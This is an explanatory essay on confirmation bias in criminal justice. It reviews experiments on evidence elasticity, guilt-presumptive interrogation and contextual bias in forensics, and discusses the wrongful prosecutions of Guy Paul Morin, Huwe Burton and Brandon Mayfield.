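Once evidence is in, investigators tend to judge it less reliable when it contradicts their main hypothesis than when it supports it. Karl Ask and Pär Anders Granhag call this asymmetrical scepticism. Ask, Rebelius and Granhag (2008), in *The 'elasticity' of criminal evidence*, found it among police trainees who were judging identical evidence. Only the implications for the suspect differed, so the trainees must have been reacting to those.

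The effect also depended on the type of evidence. Some evidence is "elastic", meaning that investigators have room to decide how much to trust it. Witness testimony is an example, because an investigator can nearly always find a reason to doubt it, such as poor light, a long delay or an old grudge, whereas there are fewer grounds for doubting a DNA profile.

In *Elasticity in Evaluations of Criminal Evidence*, Ask, Reinhard and colleagues (2011) used cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, to explain how investigators respond to evidence that contradicts their theory. They proposed that investigators can doubt the evidence if it is of a kind people consider unreliable, such as an eyewitness account, but have to change their minds about the case if it is of a kind people consider reliable, such as DNA. On this account, the same detective may seem stubborn or open-minded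 depending on which kind of evidence they receive.

Investigators can also fail to react to an alternative explanation. A second plausible suspect should make some of the evidence against the first less incriminating, because it may fit both. In a 2005 experiment by Ask and Granhag, police officers rated the findings as equally incriminating whether or not they knew of an alternative suspect. Rassin (2010), in *Blindness to alternative scenarios in evidence evaluation*, repeated this result with a mixed group of police officers, prosecutors and judges. University students did not show the same blindness. Experience clearly did not protect the professionals, but the students took part in a separate study, so it would be premature to conclude that experience makes people worse.

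Results with students also vary. Eerland and Rassin (2012) gave law students a file about a fistfight to test whether incriminating evidence impresses people more than exonerating evidence does. They also tested whether people give more weight to evidence that police found than to an equally informative failure to find any. The results only partly supported each idea.

### Police officers and four ambiguous items

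For *Cognitive Bias in the Legal System* (2017), which Florida International University summarises in *Guilty until proven innocent*, Steve Charman and colleagues recruited 89 American law enforcement officers, with an average of 20 years of experience, and 227 college students for comparison. Participants went online to read about a crime. The first evidence they saw about the suspect was incriminating, exonerating or neutral, and they said how likely they thought he was to be guilty. They then evaluated his alibi, a comparison of handwriting samples, an informant's testimony, and a facial composite of the criminal, shown alongside the suspect.

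The more strongly the officers believed in the suspect's guilt at the start, the more they believed the informant. They also saw a closer resemblance between the suspect and the composite, and between his handwriting and the sample from the crime scene. The university's summary mentions no such effect for the alibi. Charman and colleagues describe a bias snowball, in which each item that looks incriminating strengthens the belief in guilt, and the stronger belief makes the next item look more incriminating.

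These are relationships between the officers' own opinions, so differences between officers could explain some of the pattern. A naturally suspicious officer might rate the suspect as guilty, the informant as honest and the handwriting as similar without any one judgment influencing another. The study was also an online survey about a fictional crime. Still, it gives reason to doubt that two decades on the job eliminate the problem. Charman also notes that although a laboratory can keep case details from a forensic examiner, nobody can reasonably keep them from the detective who runs the case.

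### When it is reasonable to doubt

People who distrust a surprising piece of evidence are often right to do so. Suppose a detective has good grounds to be 90 percent sure of a suspect, and a witness then says whether it was him. Four witnesses in five are reliable and always correct, and the fifth is guessing, with an even chance of saying either thing. (These numbers are invented too.) Bayes' rule gives the following results:

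| | Before the witness speaks | If the witness incriminates the suspect | If the witness clears the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the witness is reliable | 80% | 88% | 44% |
| Chance that the suspect is guilty | 90% | 99% | 50% |

A perfectly rational detective therefore shows asymmetrical scepticism. She finds the same witness half as credible when he disagrees with her as when he agrees, because if the suspect is guilty, a witness who disagrees probably guessed wrong. But she also has to lower her confidence in the suspect's guilt from 90 percent to 50 percent, whereas a biased detective dismisses the witness and stays at 90 percent.

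Experiments that ask only how reliable the evidence seems are therefore limited. To show that a lower rating for unwelcome evidence reflects bias, one must also know how far the person's belief in guilt moved and how strong it deserved to be at the start. Elasticity also has a partly innocent explanation, since people ought to find DNA harder to dismiss than a witness. If 99 out of 100 sources were reliable instead of four out of five, the detective should still give the unwelcome result a 95 percent chance of being reliable, and lower the probability of guilt to about 4 percent.

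Charman's results are mixed by this standard. An officer who already has good reason to suspect someone may fairly find an informant's accusation more believable. But his suspicion should not affect how alike two handwriting samples look to him, because the shapes of the letters do not depend on who committed the crime. If he sees a closer match because he thinks the suspect is guilty, and then treats the match as further evidence of guilt, he is counting his own opinion twice.

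### Guy Paul Morin's odd remarks

Detectives investigating Christine Jessop's murder went wrong both in what evidence they looked for and in how they interpreted it. Christine disappeared on October 3, 1984, after the school bus brought her home to Queensville, Ontario, at about 3:50 p.m. Walkers found her body on December 31, about 56 kilometres away. Police arrested her neighbour, Guy Paul Morin, who was 25, and prosecutors later held his absence from her funeral against him. A jury acquitted him in 1986, but the prosecution appealed and won a second trial. According to Innocence Canada's *Guy Paul Morin*, he was convicted in July 1992, and the Ontario Court of Appeal set the conviction aside in January 1995. Fred Kaufman, a former appeal judge, then led a public inquiry that heard 120 witnesses, as the *Executive Summary* of the Commission on Proceedings Involving Guy Paul Morin records.

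Morin came to the detectives' attention on February 14, 1985, when Christine's mother and brother told Bernie Fitzpatrick and John Shephard that their neighbour was a "weird-type guy" who played the clarinet. By then, detectives had identified some 350 to 375 potential suspects. Eight days later, Fitzpatrick and Shephard questioned Morin in their car with a hidden tape recorder. They later said they had regarded him only as a witness, but Fitzpatrick had already called him a suspect in his notebook, a word he did not use there for the other neighbours. The inquiry's chapter on *The Durham Investigation and the Prosecution* describes what Morin said and did that day.

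| What Morin did or said | How detectives or prosecutors read it | A more ordinary reading |
|---|---|---|
| Came out of the house as the detectives approached | He did not want them to reach the back door | He was meeting his visitors |
| Said "otherwise I'm innocent" after a lull in a chat about woodworking | A sign of a guilty conscience | The first police force on the case had publicly called everyone in the area a suspect |
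| Said that little girls are sweet but "grow up to be corrupt" | Hostility towards girls, and so a possible motive | He had been describing Christine as an innocent child |
| Mentioned that the body lay across the Ravenshoe Road | He knew the route to the body | Any local knew the road, but the detectives came from another region and had never heard of it |
| Said that he had guessed Christine was missing when he saw police cars | A "flashing red light", according to the lead prosecutor | He had recently watched a programme about missing children, he said |

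A week after the interview, Fitzpatrick himself told Morin's sister and her husband that it was unfortunate that children grow up to be adults who hurt each other, and nobody treated his remark as evidence.

A murderer seems no more likely than an innocent neighbour to make any of these remarks. As the defence argued, a killer would be unlikely to volunteer to the police that he had predicted the girl's disappearance. Fitzpatrick also found it suspicious that Morin was so friendly and talkative, yet he had found it unusual that Morin would not give other officers his phone number. As with the funeral, almost anything Morin did could be held against him.

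Kaufman accepted that police may investigate on intuition, and he thought it unhelpful to decide afterwards which comments should have caught the detectives' attention. But he criticised them for settling on Morin and interpreting what came next in that light, when the remarks were not "hard evidence" of anything. Shephard agreed that the murder charge might have coloured his impression of the back door, which he first wrote down after Morin's arrest.

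The search for other suspects suffered as well. The police had set up two teams and would give control of the case to whichever developed the best suspect. Fitzpatrick and Shephard took over shortly after the interview. The other team, which had been investigating three main suspects, left without handing over its work. Fitzpatrick and Shephard later investigated other people, but Kaufman found that their view of Morin had influenced those efforts too. Brian Gover, one of the prosecutors, told the inquiry he thought the detectives had cleared the others simply because they felt increasingly sure about Morin.

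The police also asked an FBI profiler to describe the killer. Some features of the profile resembled Morin, but it was not a good match overall, which did not trouble the detectives. Shephard said that if it had described a woman, "probably we would have looked in the other direction". The police then gave the press an altered version, leaving out or changing the parts that did not fit Morin.

### How the timeline came to fit

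Morin had something close to an alibi. His time card showed that he left work at 3:32 p.m., and when detectives drove the route, it took 42 minutes, so he would have reached home at 4:14 if he had made no stops. Christine's mother and brother, Janet and Ken Jessop, had told the first police force that they got back from the dentist at 4:10 and found the house empty. If someone took Christine from her home before they returned, it could not have been Morin.

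The detectives went straight from this calculation to the dentist's office. The receptionist was certain that Janet Jessop had collected her son at around 4:20, and the drive home took at least 14 minutes, so they would have arrived at about 4:34. On March 6 the detectives spent two and a half hours with the family and told them that a 4:10 return was impossible. Fitzpatrick suggested that the kitchen clock might be slow. Neither detective believed this, but he wanted to give Janet Jessop a graceful way to change her account. In their report, the detectives put the family's return at around 4:35 and noted that this gave the suspect longer to pick Christine up. The later time widened Morin's window of opportunity from nothing to about 21 minutes.

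The detectives had real reasons to doubt the earlier time. The dentist and his receptionist were neutral, and the receptionist said that she had noticed the discrepancy within a day or so of the disappearance, long before anyone suspected Morin. The times the Jessops gave had also already shifted. A police report from January gave 4:20 to 4:30, and on February 14 Ken remembered his mother reading 4:20 off the clock. The Commission on Proceedings Involving Guy Paul Morin accepted that the detectives sincerely believed the later time and may have been right.

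The investigators showed bias by testing the evidence unevenly. By Fitzpatrick's account, they probably began to question the 4:10 time only after Morin had become a suspect. They trusted the dentist, who had worked out his times partly from how long examinations usually take, but gave little weight to Ken's statement that he had looked at his watch. Another inspector had checked the kitchen clock against his own watch and found it accurate, though Fitzpatrick did not know this at the time. Janet Jessop had used the same clock to time a call to her lawyer at 4:50, and the telephone company recorded the call at 4:49. Shephard did not reconsider when he heard about those records at the inquiry.

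Morin had said that he went shopping after work and got home between 4:30 and 5:00. Even if the Jessops returned at the later time, 4:35, he would have had five minutes at most, and if they were back by 4:10 or 4:20, he arrived too late. For the theory to hold, the Jessops had to be wrong about when they got home, and Morin had to be wrong or lying about when he did. Shephard nevertheless listed Morin's statement about his arrival as a reason to suspect him, on the ground that it gave Morin an opportunity.

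The clock and the telephone records had not persuaded Leo McGuigan, who led the prosecution at the second trial, that Morin was innocent. DNA evidence eventually did, but he still believed that Morin and his family had made up the alibi, and that a fellow prisoner had testified truthfully that Morin had confessed to him.

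## How interrogators and witnesses produce evidence that fits

Fitzpatrick and Shephard misread the evidence about Morin, and they also pressed two witnesses, the Jessops, to change their account by telling them that a 4:10 return was impossible. Interrogators can have a similar effect on a suspect without intending it. In what psychologists call behavioural confirmation, one person's expectation about another shapes how she treats him, and he responds in ways that seem to prove her right.

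### From expectation to defensiveness

An interrogator who expects guilt might ask "Why did you take the money?" instead of "What did you do after lunch?" The innocent suspect says he didn't take any money. She thinks a thief would say that too, so she repeats the question, interrupts his answer and tells him nobody will believe it. He becomes anxious and starts to protest. She takes this as a sign that he has something to hide and presses harder. By the end she is surer of his guilt than when she began, and anyone who listens to the recording can hear how defensive he sounded.

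The interrogator's mistake is to forget how her own questions affected the suspect's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of guilty suspects and 20 percent of innocent ones become defensive under neutral questioning. Defensiveness then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Under accusation, the figures rise to 90 and 80 percent, and the ratio falls to about 1.1. If she starts at even odds and the suspect becomes defensive under accusation, she should be 53 percent sure of his guilt, but she will be 75 percent sure if she treats his behaviour as a response to neutral questioning.

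Interrogators often start out certain that the suspect is guilty. *I think you did it!*, by Portnoy, Hope and colleagues, cites a 1992 analysis of 1,067 suspect interviews in the United Kingdom, in which the interviewer was already certain of guilt in 73 percent of cases. Many of those interviewers were presumably right, since police usually have some evidence before they question a suspect. The danger is that when an interviewer is wrong, the interview may not reveal the mistake.

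### Fifty-two interrogators and fifty-two suspects

Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003), in *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, tested this process with 104 psychology students. Half played suspects in a mock theft, some guilty and some innocent. The other half played interrogators, and the researchers led some to believe that most suspects were guilty and others that most were innocent. The researchers randomly assigned 13 pairs to each combination of guilt and expectation, so an interrogator's expectation did not depend on the suspect.

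Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques, pushed harder for a confession and were more likely to judge the suspect guilty. These differences were largest when the suspect was innocent, according to the abstract of *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room*. One possible reason is that innocent suspects stuck to their true story, which an interrogator expecting guilt could mistake for stubbornness.

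The interrogators' verdicts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who has heard that most suspects are guilty ought to reach a guilty verdict more often. But hearing this doesn't justify putting extra pressure on innocent people.

In the second phase, 78 other students listened to recordings of four interrogations, one from each group. Some heard only the interrogator, some only the suspect, and some both. They judged suspects more defensive, and somewhat more guilty, when the interrogator had expected guilt. These listeners had not received the interrogators' misleading base rate, so the difference must have come from the recordings. Kassin and colleagues concluded that the listeners made too little allowance for how the interrogator's tactics had affected the suspect.

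The effect on perceived guilt was modest, and 13 pairs per group is a small sample. The interrogators were untrained students, and nobody risked prison.

### Later tests

The interrogators in that experiment varied their questions, techniques and pressure all at once. In 2008, Hill, Memon and McGeorge tested the effect of the questions alone. They first had mock interviewers write questions, and those who expected a guilty suspect wrote a higher proportion of guilt-presumptive ones. A confederate then telephoned new mock suspects, some guilty of cheating and some innocent, and asked each either guilt-presumptive or neutral questions.

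Portnoy and colleagues report that suspects who heard the guilt-presumptive questions felt more pressure to confess, and that listeners rated them as more nervous, defensive and guilty. Innocent suspects seemed guiltier than guilty ones under such questions. If that held in real interrogations, seeming guilty under accusation would be slight evidence of innocence. However, Heath (2021) notes that the questions did not change how many suspects confessed.

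Portnoy and colleagues then tested whether the way an interviewer treats innocent people affects what they say. Participants did four office tasks in a room where someone had left a wallet on a laptop, while a hidden camera filmed them. Afterwards an experimenter told them that the wallet was missing and that they were suspects. An interviewer treated each participant as guilty, as innocent or neutrally, then listened to their alibi without comment. The researchers checked the alibis against the film.

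The number of correct details and the accuracy of the alibis did not differ significantly between the three groups, which had 90 participants in total. The data were about four times as likely if the interviewer's attitude had no effect on the number of details as if it had one, and about eight times as likely if it had no effect on accuracy as if it had one. Participants noticed when the interviewer treated them as guilty rather than innocent, so the manipulation had worked.

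This result limits the earlier findings but does not contradict them, because the experiment measured the content of an alibi and not how nervous the speaker seemed. An innocent person may therefore give an accurate account and still look guilty. The interviewer also conveyed her belief only before the suspect gave the alibi, whereas suspects in the earlier studies had to answer one question after another. The sample was also too small to detect minor effects reliably.

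### Questioning someone who is already in custody

Researchers gave the interrogators in these experiments an expectation, whereas real investigators form their own, for example when they decide to take someone into custody. Fahsing and Ask found that reading about an arrest did little to narrow the range of explanations people thought of. Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2018), in *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations*, studied how an arrest affects the questions police ask the suspect.

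Researchers gave 60 Swedish police officers 12 short case descriptions, pretested to make sure people disagreed about whether to apprehend the suspect. In one, Linda Berggren says her partner, Mats Alvarsson, pushed her into a wall during an argument about their separation. He says she is lying to get back at him for an affair. She has no marks from that day, but shows photographs of bruises she says he caused earlier.

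In four of the cases, the officers decided for themselves whether to apprehend the suspect. In another four they learned a colleague's decision, and in another four a prosecutor's. They then wrote six questions for the interrogation. Next they picked six from a list of six guilt-presumptive questions ("Why did you push Linda into the wall?") and six neutral ones ("What happened in the apartment?"). Finally they learned whether the suspect had denied the crime or confessed, and rated how trustworthy the statement was.

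| Who decided whether to apprehend | Guilt presumption in the officers' own questions (4 = neutral, 7 = complete) | Guilt-presumptive questions picked from the list, out of six | Trust in the suspect's statement, out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer | 5.30 if apprehended, 4.22 if not | 2.15 if apprehended, 2.33 if not | 2.83 if apprehended, 3.66 if not |
| A colleague | 5.17 if apprehended, 4.47 if not | 2.09 if apprehended, 2.02 if not | 3.22 if apprehended, 3.30 if not |
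| A prosecutor | 5.22 if apprehended, 4.57 if not | 2.23 if apprehended, 2.00 if not | 3.22 if apprehended, 2.96 if not |

The officers' own questions presumed more guilt when the suspect was in custody, no matter who had made the custody decision. The best evidence that custody caused this comes from the cases where a colleague or prosecutor decided, because the researchers fixed those decisions in advance and balanced them across the cases. About half of the officers guessed that the study concerned objectivity or bias, but neither this nor their years of experience made a significant difference to their questions.

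The results on trust are harder to interpret. Officers trusted suspects less after apprehending them, but their trust did not drop significantly when someone else had made the decision. Lidén and colleagues think this shows that people defend their own decisions. It could equally be that officers who found Mats unconvincing both apprehended him and disbelieved his denial. The researchers checked that officers had not simply apprehended the suspects in the more incriminating cases, but individual officers could still have viewed the same case differently.

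A second experiment, with 60 law and psychology students, had similar results. Custody made the students' own questions more guilt-presumptive but had no significant effect on which questions they picked from the list.

The experiments also tested two debiasing techniques. One was to have someone other than the apprehending officer conduct the interrogation. This had little effect on the questions, as the differences between decision-makers were small and were not statistically significant in the detailed comparisons. The new interrogator still knew about the apprehension, which Lidén and colleagues thought police could hardly keep secret in practice. They nevertheless recommend using a different officer whenever one is available.

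The other technique was to have people choose questions from the list instead of writing their own. Lidén and colleagues reasoned that this would leave them more attention for checking the questions for bias. In the first two experiments, everyone used the list after writing their own questions, so practice could have affected the result. In the third, 60 psychology students either wrote questions or used the list. On a scale from 0 to 6, guilt presumption averaged 4.07 for those who wrote their own and 2.34 for those who used the list.

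The scoring exaggerates that gap. The list score counts guilt-presumptive choices, so six perfectly neutral questions would score 0 if a student picked them from the list but 3 if the student wrote them. Independent judges had rated the listed questions on a seven-point scale, where the guilt-presumptive ones averaged 5.84 and the neutral ones 2.69. By those ratings, students using the list would average about 3.9 and students writing their own about 5.1, which removes roughly a third of the gap.

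A fairer test is whether custody changed the questions within each method. Custody changed the questions when students wrote their own but made almost no difference when they used the list, which suggests that the list helps. But Lidén and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list suits few real interrogations, because nobody can predict what a suspect will say. They suggest open prompts, such as asking the suspect to tell everything he remembers, which require less thought from the interrogator and don't presume guilt.

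### How pressure produces a confession

In the Reid technique, the most influential approach in American police training, investigators presume guilt based on a suspect's demeanour. The investigator first asks 15 to 20 questions and watches for supposed signs of lying, such as slouching or looking away. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reports that research does not support this method. If the investigator decides that the suspect is lying, a nine-step interrogation begins with a flat assertion of guilt. The interrogator rejects denials and may present false evidence. Eventually she asks the suspect to choose between two confessions, for instance to cold-blooded murder or to an accident, and does not offer innocence as an option.

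Some innocent suspects confess even though they know they are innocent. They want to sleep, go home or secure a promised reward, and the immediate relief outweighs a punishment that seems distant. Others come to doubt their own memory. In 1973, police told 18-year-old Peter Reilly, who had found his mother dying, that he had failed a lie-detector test and that the test was infallible. Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it", then described a vivid false memory of cutting her throat.

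According to Kassin and colleagues' 2025 review, 13 percent of the wrongly convicted people in the National Registry of Exonerations had confessed, as had 23 percent of those in homicide cases. The true number of false confessions is unknown, partly because the registry leaves out innocent people whom the authorities cleared before trial.

A false confession can contain convincing details that the suspect picked up from the interrogators. In 2001, police in Brooklyn questioned Bladimil Arroyo about a man they believed had been stabbed, and Arroyo confessed in detail to stabbing him. The medical examiner then found that the victim had been shot. The killer would have known this, so Arroyo's mistake was strong evidence that he was innocent and was repeating what the police had told him. But the prosecution told the jury that Arroyo had claimed a stabbing to play down his part in the crime,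 and the jury convicted him. The Innocence Project reports that he went free in 2019, after prosecutors reinvestigated.

### Witnesses who hear about the confession

A confession can also change evidence from people who were not at the interrogation. Lisa Hasel and Saul Kassin showed this in a 2009 experiment. Participants saw a staged theft and then looked at a line-up that did not include the thief, so anyone they picked was innocent. Two days later, the researchers told some of them that a particular member of the line-up had confessed. Of those who had picked somebody else, 61 percent changed their identification. Of those who had picked nobody, half now identified the confessor.

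It is reasonable to think that a man who has confessed is more likely to be guilty. But an identification is useful to a court only if it comes from what the witness saw. These participants had learned nothing new about the thief's face, and a jury hearing them would have believed that it had two pieces of evidence when it really had one. (Counting dependent evidence twice also causes trouble later in a case.)

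*Confessions That Corrupt* (Kassin, Bogart and Kerner, 2012) found a similar pattern in the case files of people whom DNA later cleared. Cases with false confessions were significantly more likely than cases with mistaken eyewitnesses to contain several kinds of bad evidence. Flawed forensic science accompanied the false confessions most often, followed by mistaken eyewitnesses and then informants. This fits the idea that confessions corrupt other evidence, but the experiment is better evidence of cause, because careless investigators could produce both a false confession and a bad laboratory report without one causing the other.

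Witnesses can become more certain just from hearing that they picked the suspect, even without news of a confession. In 1998, Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people a security video and asked them to find the gunman in a set of photographs that did not include him. All 352 witnesses picked an innocent man. The researchers told some that they had identified the suspect, told others that the suspect was a different man, and gave the rest no feedback. Those told they had identified the suspect later remembered being more certain when they chose, getting a better view of the gunman, and deciding more quickly. The effect was just as large among witnesses who denied that the feedback had influenced them.

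When a detective's feedback makes a witness more confident, that confidence reflects the detective's own belief. Asking witnesses how certain they were before giving them any feedback reduced this distortion but didn't remove it. A line-up administrator who doesn't know which person is the suspect cannot give this kind of feedback.

Confirming feedback also makes it harder for others to tell when a witness is mistaken. Laura Smalarz and Wells (2014) filmed accurate and mistaken witnesses giving testimony and asked viewers which witnesses they believed. Viewers believed accurate witnesses more often than mistaken ones when the witnesses had received no feedback, but believed both at nearly the same rate when the witnesses had received confirming feedback.

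### Huwe Burton and the stolen car

On January 3, 1989, 16-year-old Huwe Burton came home from school in the Bronx and found his mother, Keziah, stabbed to death in her bedroom. Her car was missing, KTLA reports. According to court papers described in Pulse Uganda's *He spent 19 years in prison for murder*, investigators suspected that an insider had killed her and staged the scene. Burton's father was in Jamaica, so they focused on the son.

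The detectives questioned Burton without a lawyer or relative present. His girlfriend was 13, and they led him to believe that he would not be charged with statutory rape if he confessed to killing his mother. They also convinced him that the case would go to Family Court, which would treat the death as an accident. This made confessing look safer to a frightened teenager. He confessed in writing and on video, and said that he had given his mother's car to a drug dealer as payment. He recanted as soon as he was out of police custody, according to the Innocence Project.

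Five days after the confession, police found Emanuel Green driving the missing car. Green was 26, rented the downstairs apartment in the victim's building and had a history of violent offences. Burton had said that a dealer had the car, so finding Green with it cast doubt on the confession and pointed to another suspect.

The detectives who had taken Burton's confession also questioned Green. According to Innocence Project's *Huwe Burton*, Green said in written and videotaped statements that Burton had stabbed his mother and then asked him for help. Green said he had made the scene look like a rape and robbery, and claimed he had promised to sell the car and split the money. His statements explained why he had the victim's car by making him an accomplice, while still naming Burton as the killer.

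Green could have had an accomplice, so finding him in the car did not by itself clear Burton. But Green had an obvious reason to blame someone else. He would probably have accused Burton whether or not Burton was guilty, so the detectives should have given the accusation a likelihood ratio close to 1. Its agreement with their theory was also weak evidence, because they already had that theory when they questioned him. Green died before the trial and never testified. A jury convicted Burton in 1991.

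Decades later, Burton's lawyers and the Bronx District Attorney's Conviction Integrity Unit spent two years reinvestigating the case together. As Innocence Project's *Bronx Man's 1991 Murder Conviction Vacated* explains, they relied on research into coercive interrogation and on Green's background, which strongly supported the defence's argument that Green had acted alone. They also found that, three months before Burton's confession, the same detectives had obtained false confessions from two other people, whom Center on Wrongful Convictions' *Huwe Burton* names as Dennis Coss and Kelvin Parker. The unit agreed that detectives had coerced Burton's confession. No court ever tried Green for the murder, so his guilt remains unproven.

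Justice Steven Barrett vacated Burton's conviction on January 24, 2019 (Innocence Project, *See These Inspirational Photos and Quotes from Huwe Burton's Exoneration*, 2019). Burton had been on parole since 2009. At his parole hearings he had again said that he stabbed his mother, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' account, reposted in *Huwe Burton* (2019). The Conviction Integrity Unit did not treat this as an admission of guilt because it considered the statement necessary to get parole.

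## How one error spreads to experts, prosecutors and courts

Other people are supposed to catch a detective's mistakes. A laboratory examines the evidence, a second examiner verifies the result, a prosecutor reviews the file, and a judge or jury hears both sides. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) compares these checks to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. An error gets through only if the holes line up, which should seldom happen if the checkers work independently but is more likely if they know what the others have concluded.

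### A fingerprint from Madrid

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and asked other countries, through Interpol, to help identify fingerprints from the investigation. The FBI wrongly matched a print on the bag to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, who then spent two weeks in jail. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, explains how three experienced FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert all misidentified the print.

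Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked features of the print for a computer to compare with databases of the fingerprints of over 47 million people. The computer produced lists of up to 20 candidates, and Mayfield's left index fingerprint was fourth on one of them. Police had taken his prints when they arrested him as a teenager, on a charge that did not lead to a conviction. Green decided that the fingerprint matched and, following normal practice, did not compare the remaining candidates on that list.

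The print on the bag really came from an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, who was not in the database. The search could therefore return only the wrong people, and it was designed to pick the most similar ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in ten million has a finger that resembles a given crime-scene print this closely. Such a resemblance would be strong evidence against someone detectives already suspected for other reasons. But a database of 47 million people would contain about five people with such a finger by chance.

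Fingerprint examiners compare "points", the places where a ridge ends or splits. Ten points in the Madrid print lay in much the same arrangement on Mayfield's finger and on Daoud's, a very unusual coincidence. The examiners then reasoned backwards, using Mayfield's clear print to interpret murky parts of the Madrid print, and so "found" features there that did not exist. Agreement produced this way is hardly evidence that two prints match. The examiners also relied on details as small as pores, none of which turned out to correspond to Daoud's prints.

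Under FBI rules, a single difference without a valid explanation ruled out a match. The whole upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's fingerprint. The examiners attributed this to a second touch, by another finger or another person, although the ridges flowed consistently across the gap and the pressure looked the same on both sides. They also had a plausible explanation for each of the other differences, but the Office of the Inspector General concluded that the match depended on too many such explanations.

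### Colleagues who agreed

The FBI required a second examiner to verify every match, and it used John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, who knew that Green had already identified someone. Michael Wieners, the unit chief, told Green that the comparison looked good, though the upper left corner gave him "heartburn from the get-go". At least two more examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences. Both stopped because they ran short of time, and one of them may have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing.

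Several members of an international panel that reviewed the case thought knowing Green's conclusion had tainted Massey's verification. The Office of the Inspector General found no compelling evidence of this. Massey declined an interview, and the FBI had not required him to write down his reasoning. Kenneth Moses, the expert the court later appointed, had no FBI colleague to contradict, but he also matched the print to Mayfield.

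That is a good argument that office pressure didn't cause the mistake, but a weaker argument that expectation didn't. The court had asked Moses to review the FBI's identification, so he presumably knew what the FBI had concluded. Still, the prints looked unusually alike, so an examiner who knew nothing of Green's conclusion might have made the same mistake.

### The Spanish objection

On April 13, Spanish police reported that their own comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. Two days later, the FBI laboratory said it was absolutely confident of the match. It had not yet found out why the Spanish police disagreed, and it did not ask an examiner new to the case to check the match.

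The Spanish report was somewhat ambiguous because Spanish police called any comparison without a match negative, whereas the FBI distinguished between ruling someone out and being unable to decide. Wieners flew to Madrid on April 21 to discuss it. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity, but they objected to the upper left corner, which had also bothered him. He offered an explanation for each difference, and they agreed to look again.

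By then the FBI examiners had heard about Mayfield's life. Green had not known Mayfield's name or religion when he made the match, but the match led agents to watch Mayfield around the clock and secretly search his home and office. They learned that he was a Muslim, had married an Egyptian immigrant and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. None of this tied him to Madrid. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have re-examined the print more sceptically if it had pointed to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing-machine advertisements. The Office of the Inspector General blamed the laboratory's failure to reconsider mainly on the similarity of the prints and on overconfidence, but thought that facts from the field investigation, including Mayfield's religion, had contributed.

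The agents also had to explain how Mayfield's fingerprint could have reached Spain. They found no record of recent foreign travel, and his passport had expired. They considered whether he had travelled under an alias or had touched the bag in the United States before someone took it to Europe.

Meanwhile, Mayfield's family had noticed footprints in the carpet after agents searched their home. Agents saw Mayfield pull into driveways, turn around and circle his house, apparently to check whether anyone was following him. When journalists began asking about an American suspect, the head of the Portland FBI office pressed for an immediate arrest. Karin Immergut, the chief federal prosecutor in Oregon, said one reason for it was that Mayfield seemed to suspect he was under surveillance. Like the interrogators in the experiments on behavioural confirmation, the agents had helped to cause the behaviour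 that worried them.

They did not have enough evidence to charge him, so on May 6 they arrested him as a material witness, someone whose testimony a court needs. On May 19, Moses confirmed the FBI's match. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that the print was Daoud's.

### Testing examiners with misleading information

Dror's experiments tested whether contextual information, meaning facts about a case that an examiner does not need for the task, can change an expert's judgment. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005) showed five fingerprint experts prints that they had matched in earlier casework, but falsely told them that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. According to The Psychologist, only one expert still declared a match, three said that the prints did not match,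 and one could not decide.

The result is striking, but the study was very small. Nobody re-examined the prints without the misleading story, so some of the experts might have changed their minds anyway. The story also pushed them away from a match, whereas the main worry in a criminal case is a push towards one. If the story had been true, doubting the match would have been reasonable, although a court wants the expert's own reading of the ridges.

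In 2011, Dror and Greg Hampikian ran a similar test with DNA, using a mixed sample from a gang rape. The two original analysts knew that one of the accused had testified against another man, and they had concluded that this man might have contributed to the mixture. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other analysts without mentioning the testimony. Twelve excluded the man, four called the evidence inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analysts. Different laboratory standards could explain part of the gap, and only two analysts had known about the testimony. The 17 also disagreed among themselves, so the mixture evidently left room for judgment.

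Context has more influence when the comparison is hard. In *A Biased Opinion*, researchers told participants a DNA test result before they compared fingerprints. The result swayed participants more when the researchers made the prints harder to compare.

Contextual bias does not always favour the prosecution. *Testing Potential Contextual Bias Effects During Verification Stage* (2009) found that context during verification affected laypeople more than fingerprint specialists, and made the specialists more reluctant to declare a match.

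*Cognitive bias research in forensic science* (Cooper and Meterko, 2020), the broadest survey of this research, reviewed 29 studies. Eleven were on fingerprints, and each of 13 other fields had only one to three. Analysts' conclusions changed with information about the suspect or the crime in nine studies, with how they used comparison samples in four, and with knowledge of an earlier examiner's conclusion in another four. The last two influences may have misled Green and Massey.

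This is fairly good evidence that forensic examiners are susceptible, but it does not give an error rate for real casework. Curley, Munro and colleagues, in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, warn that flawed methods and unrealistic conditions limit how far the findings apply. An examiner in an experiment may guess its purpose, and her mistakes cannot send anyone to prison. But examiners are often exposed to contextual information in practice. Dror cites research in which fingerprint experts were told about the suspect's criminal history more than 40 percent of the time.

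### Counting the same evidence twice

Dror distinguishes two ways bias spreads. In a bias cascade, the same piece of information, such as a suspect's criminal record, influences several people. In a bias snowball, each person's biased conclusion gives the next person another reason to agree. For example, a DNA analyst hears that an eyewitness has picked out the suspect, and then a fingerprint examiner hears about both the eyewitness and the DNA result. Charman and colleagues described a similar snowball in individual officers.

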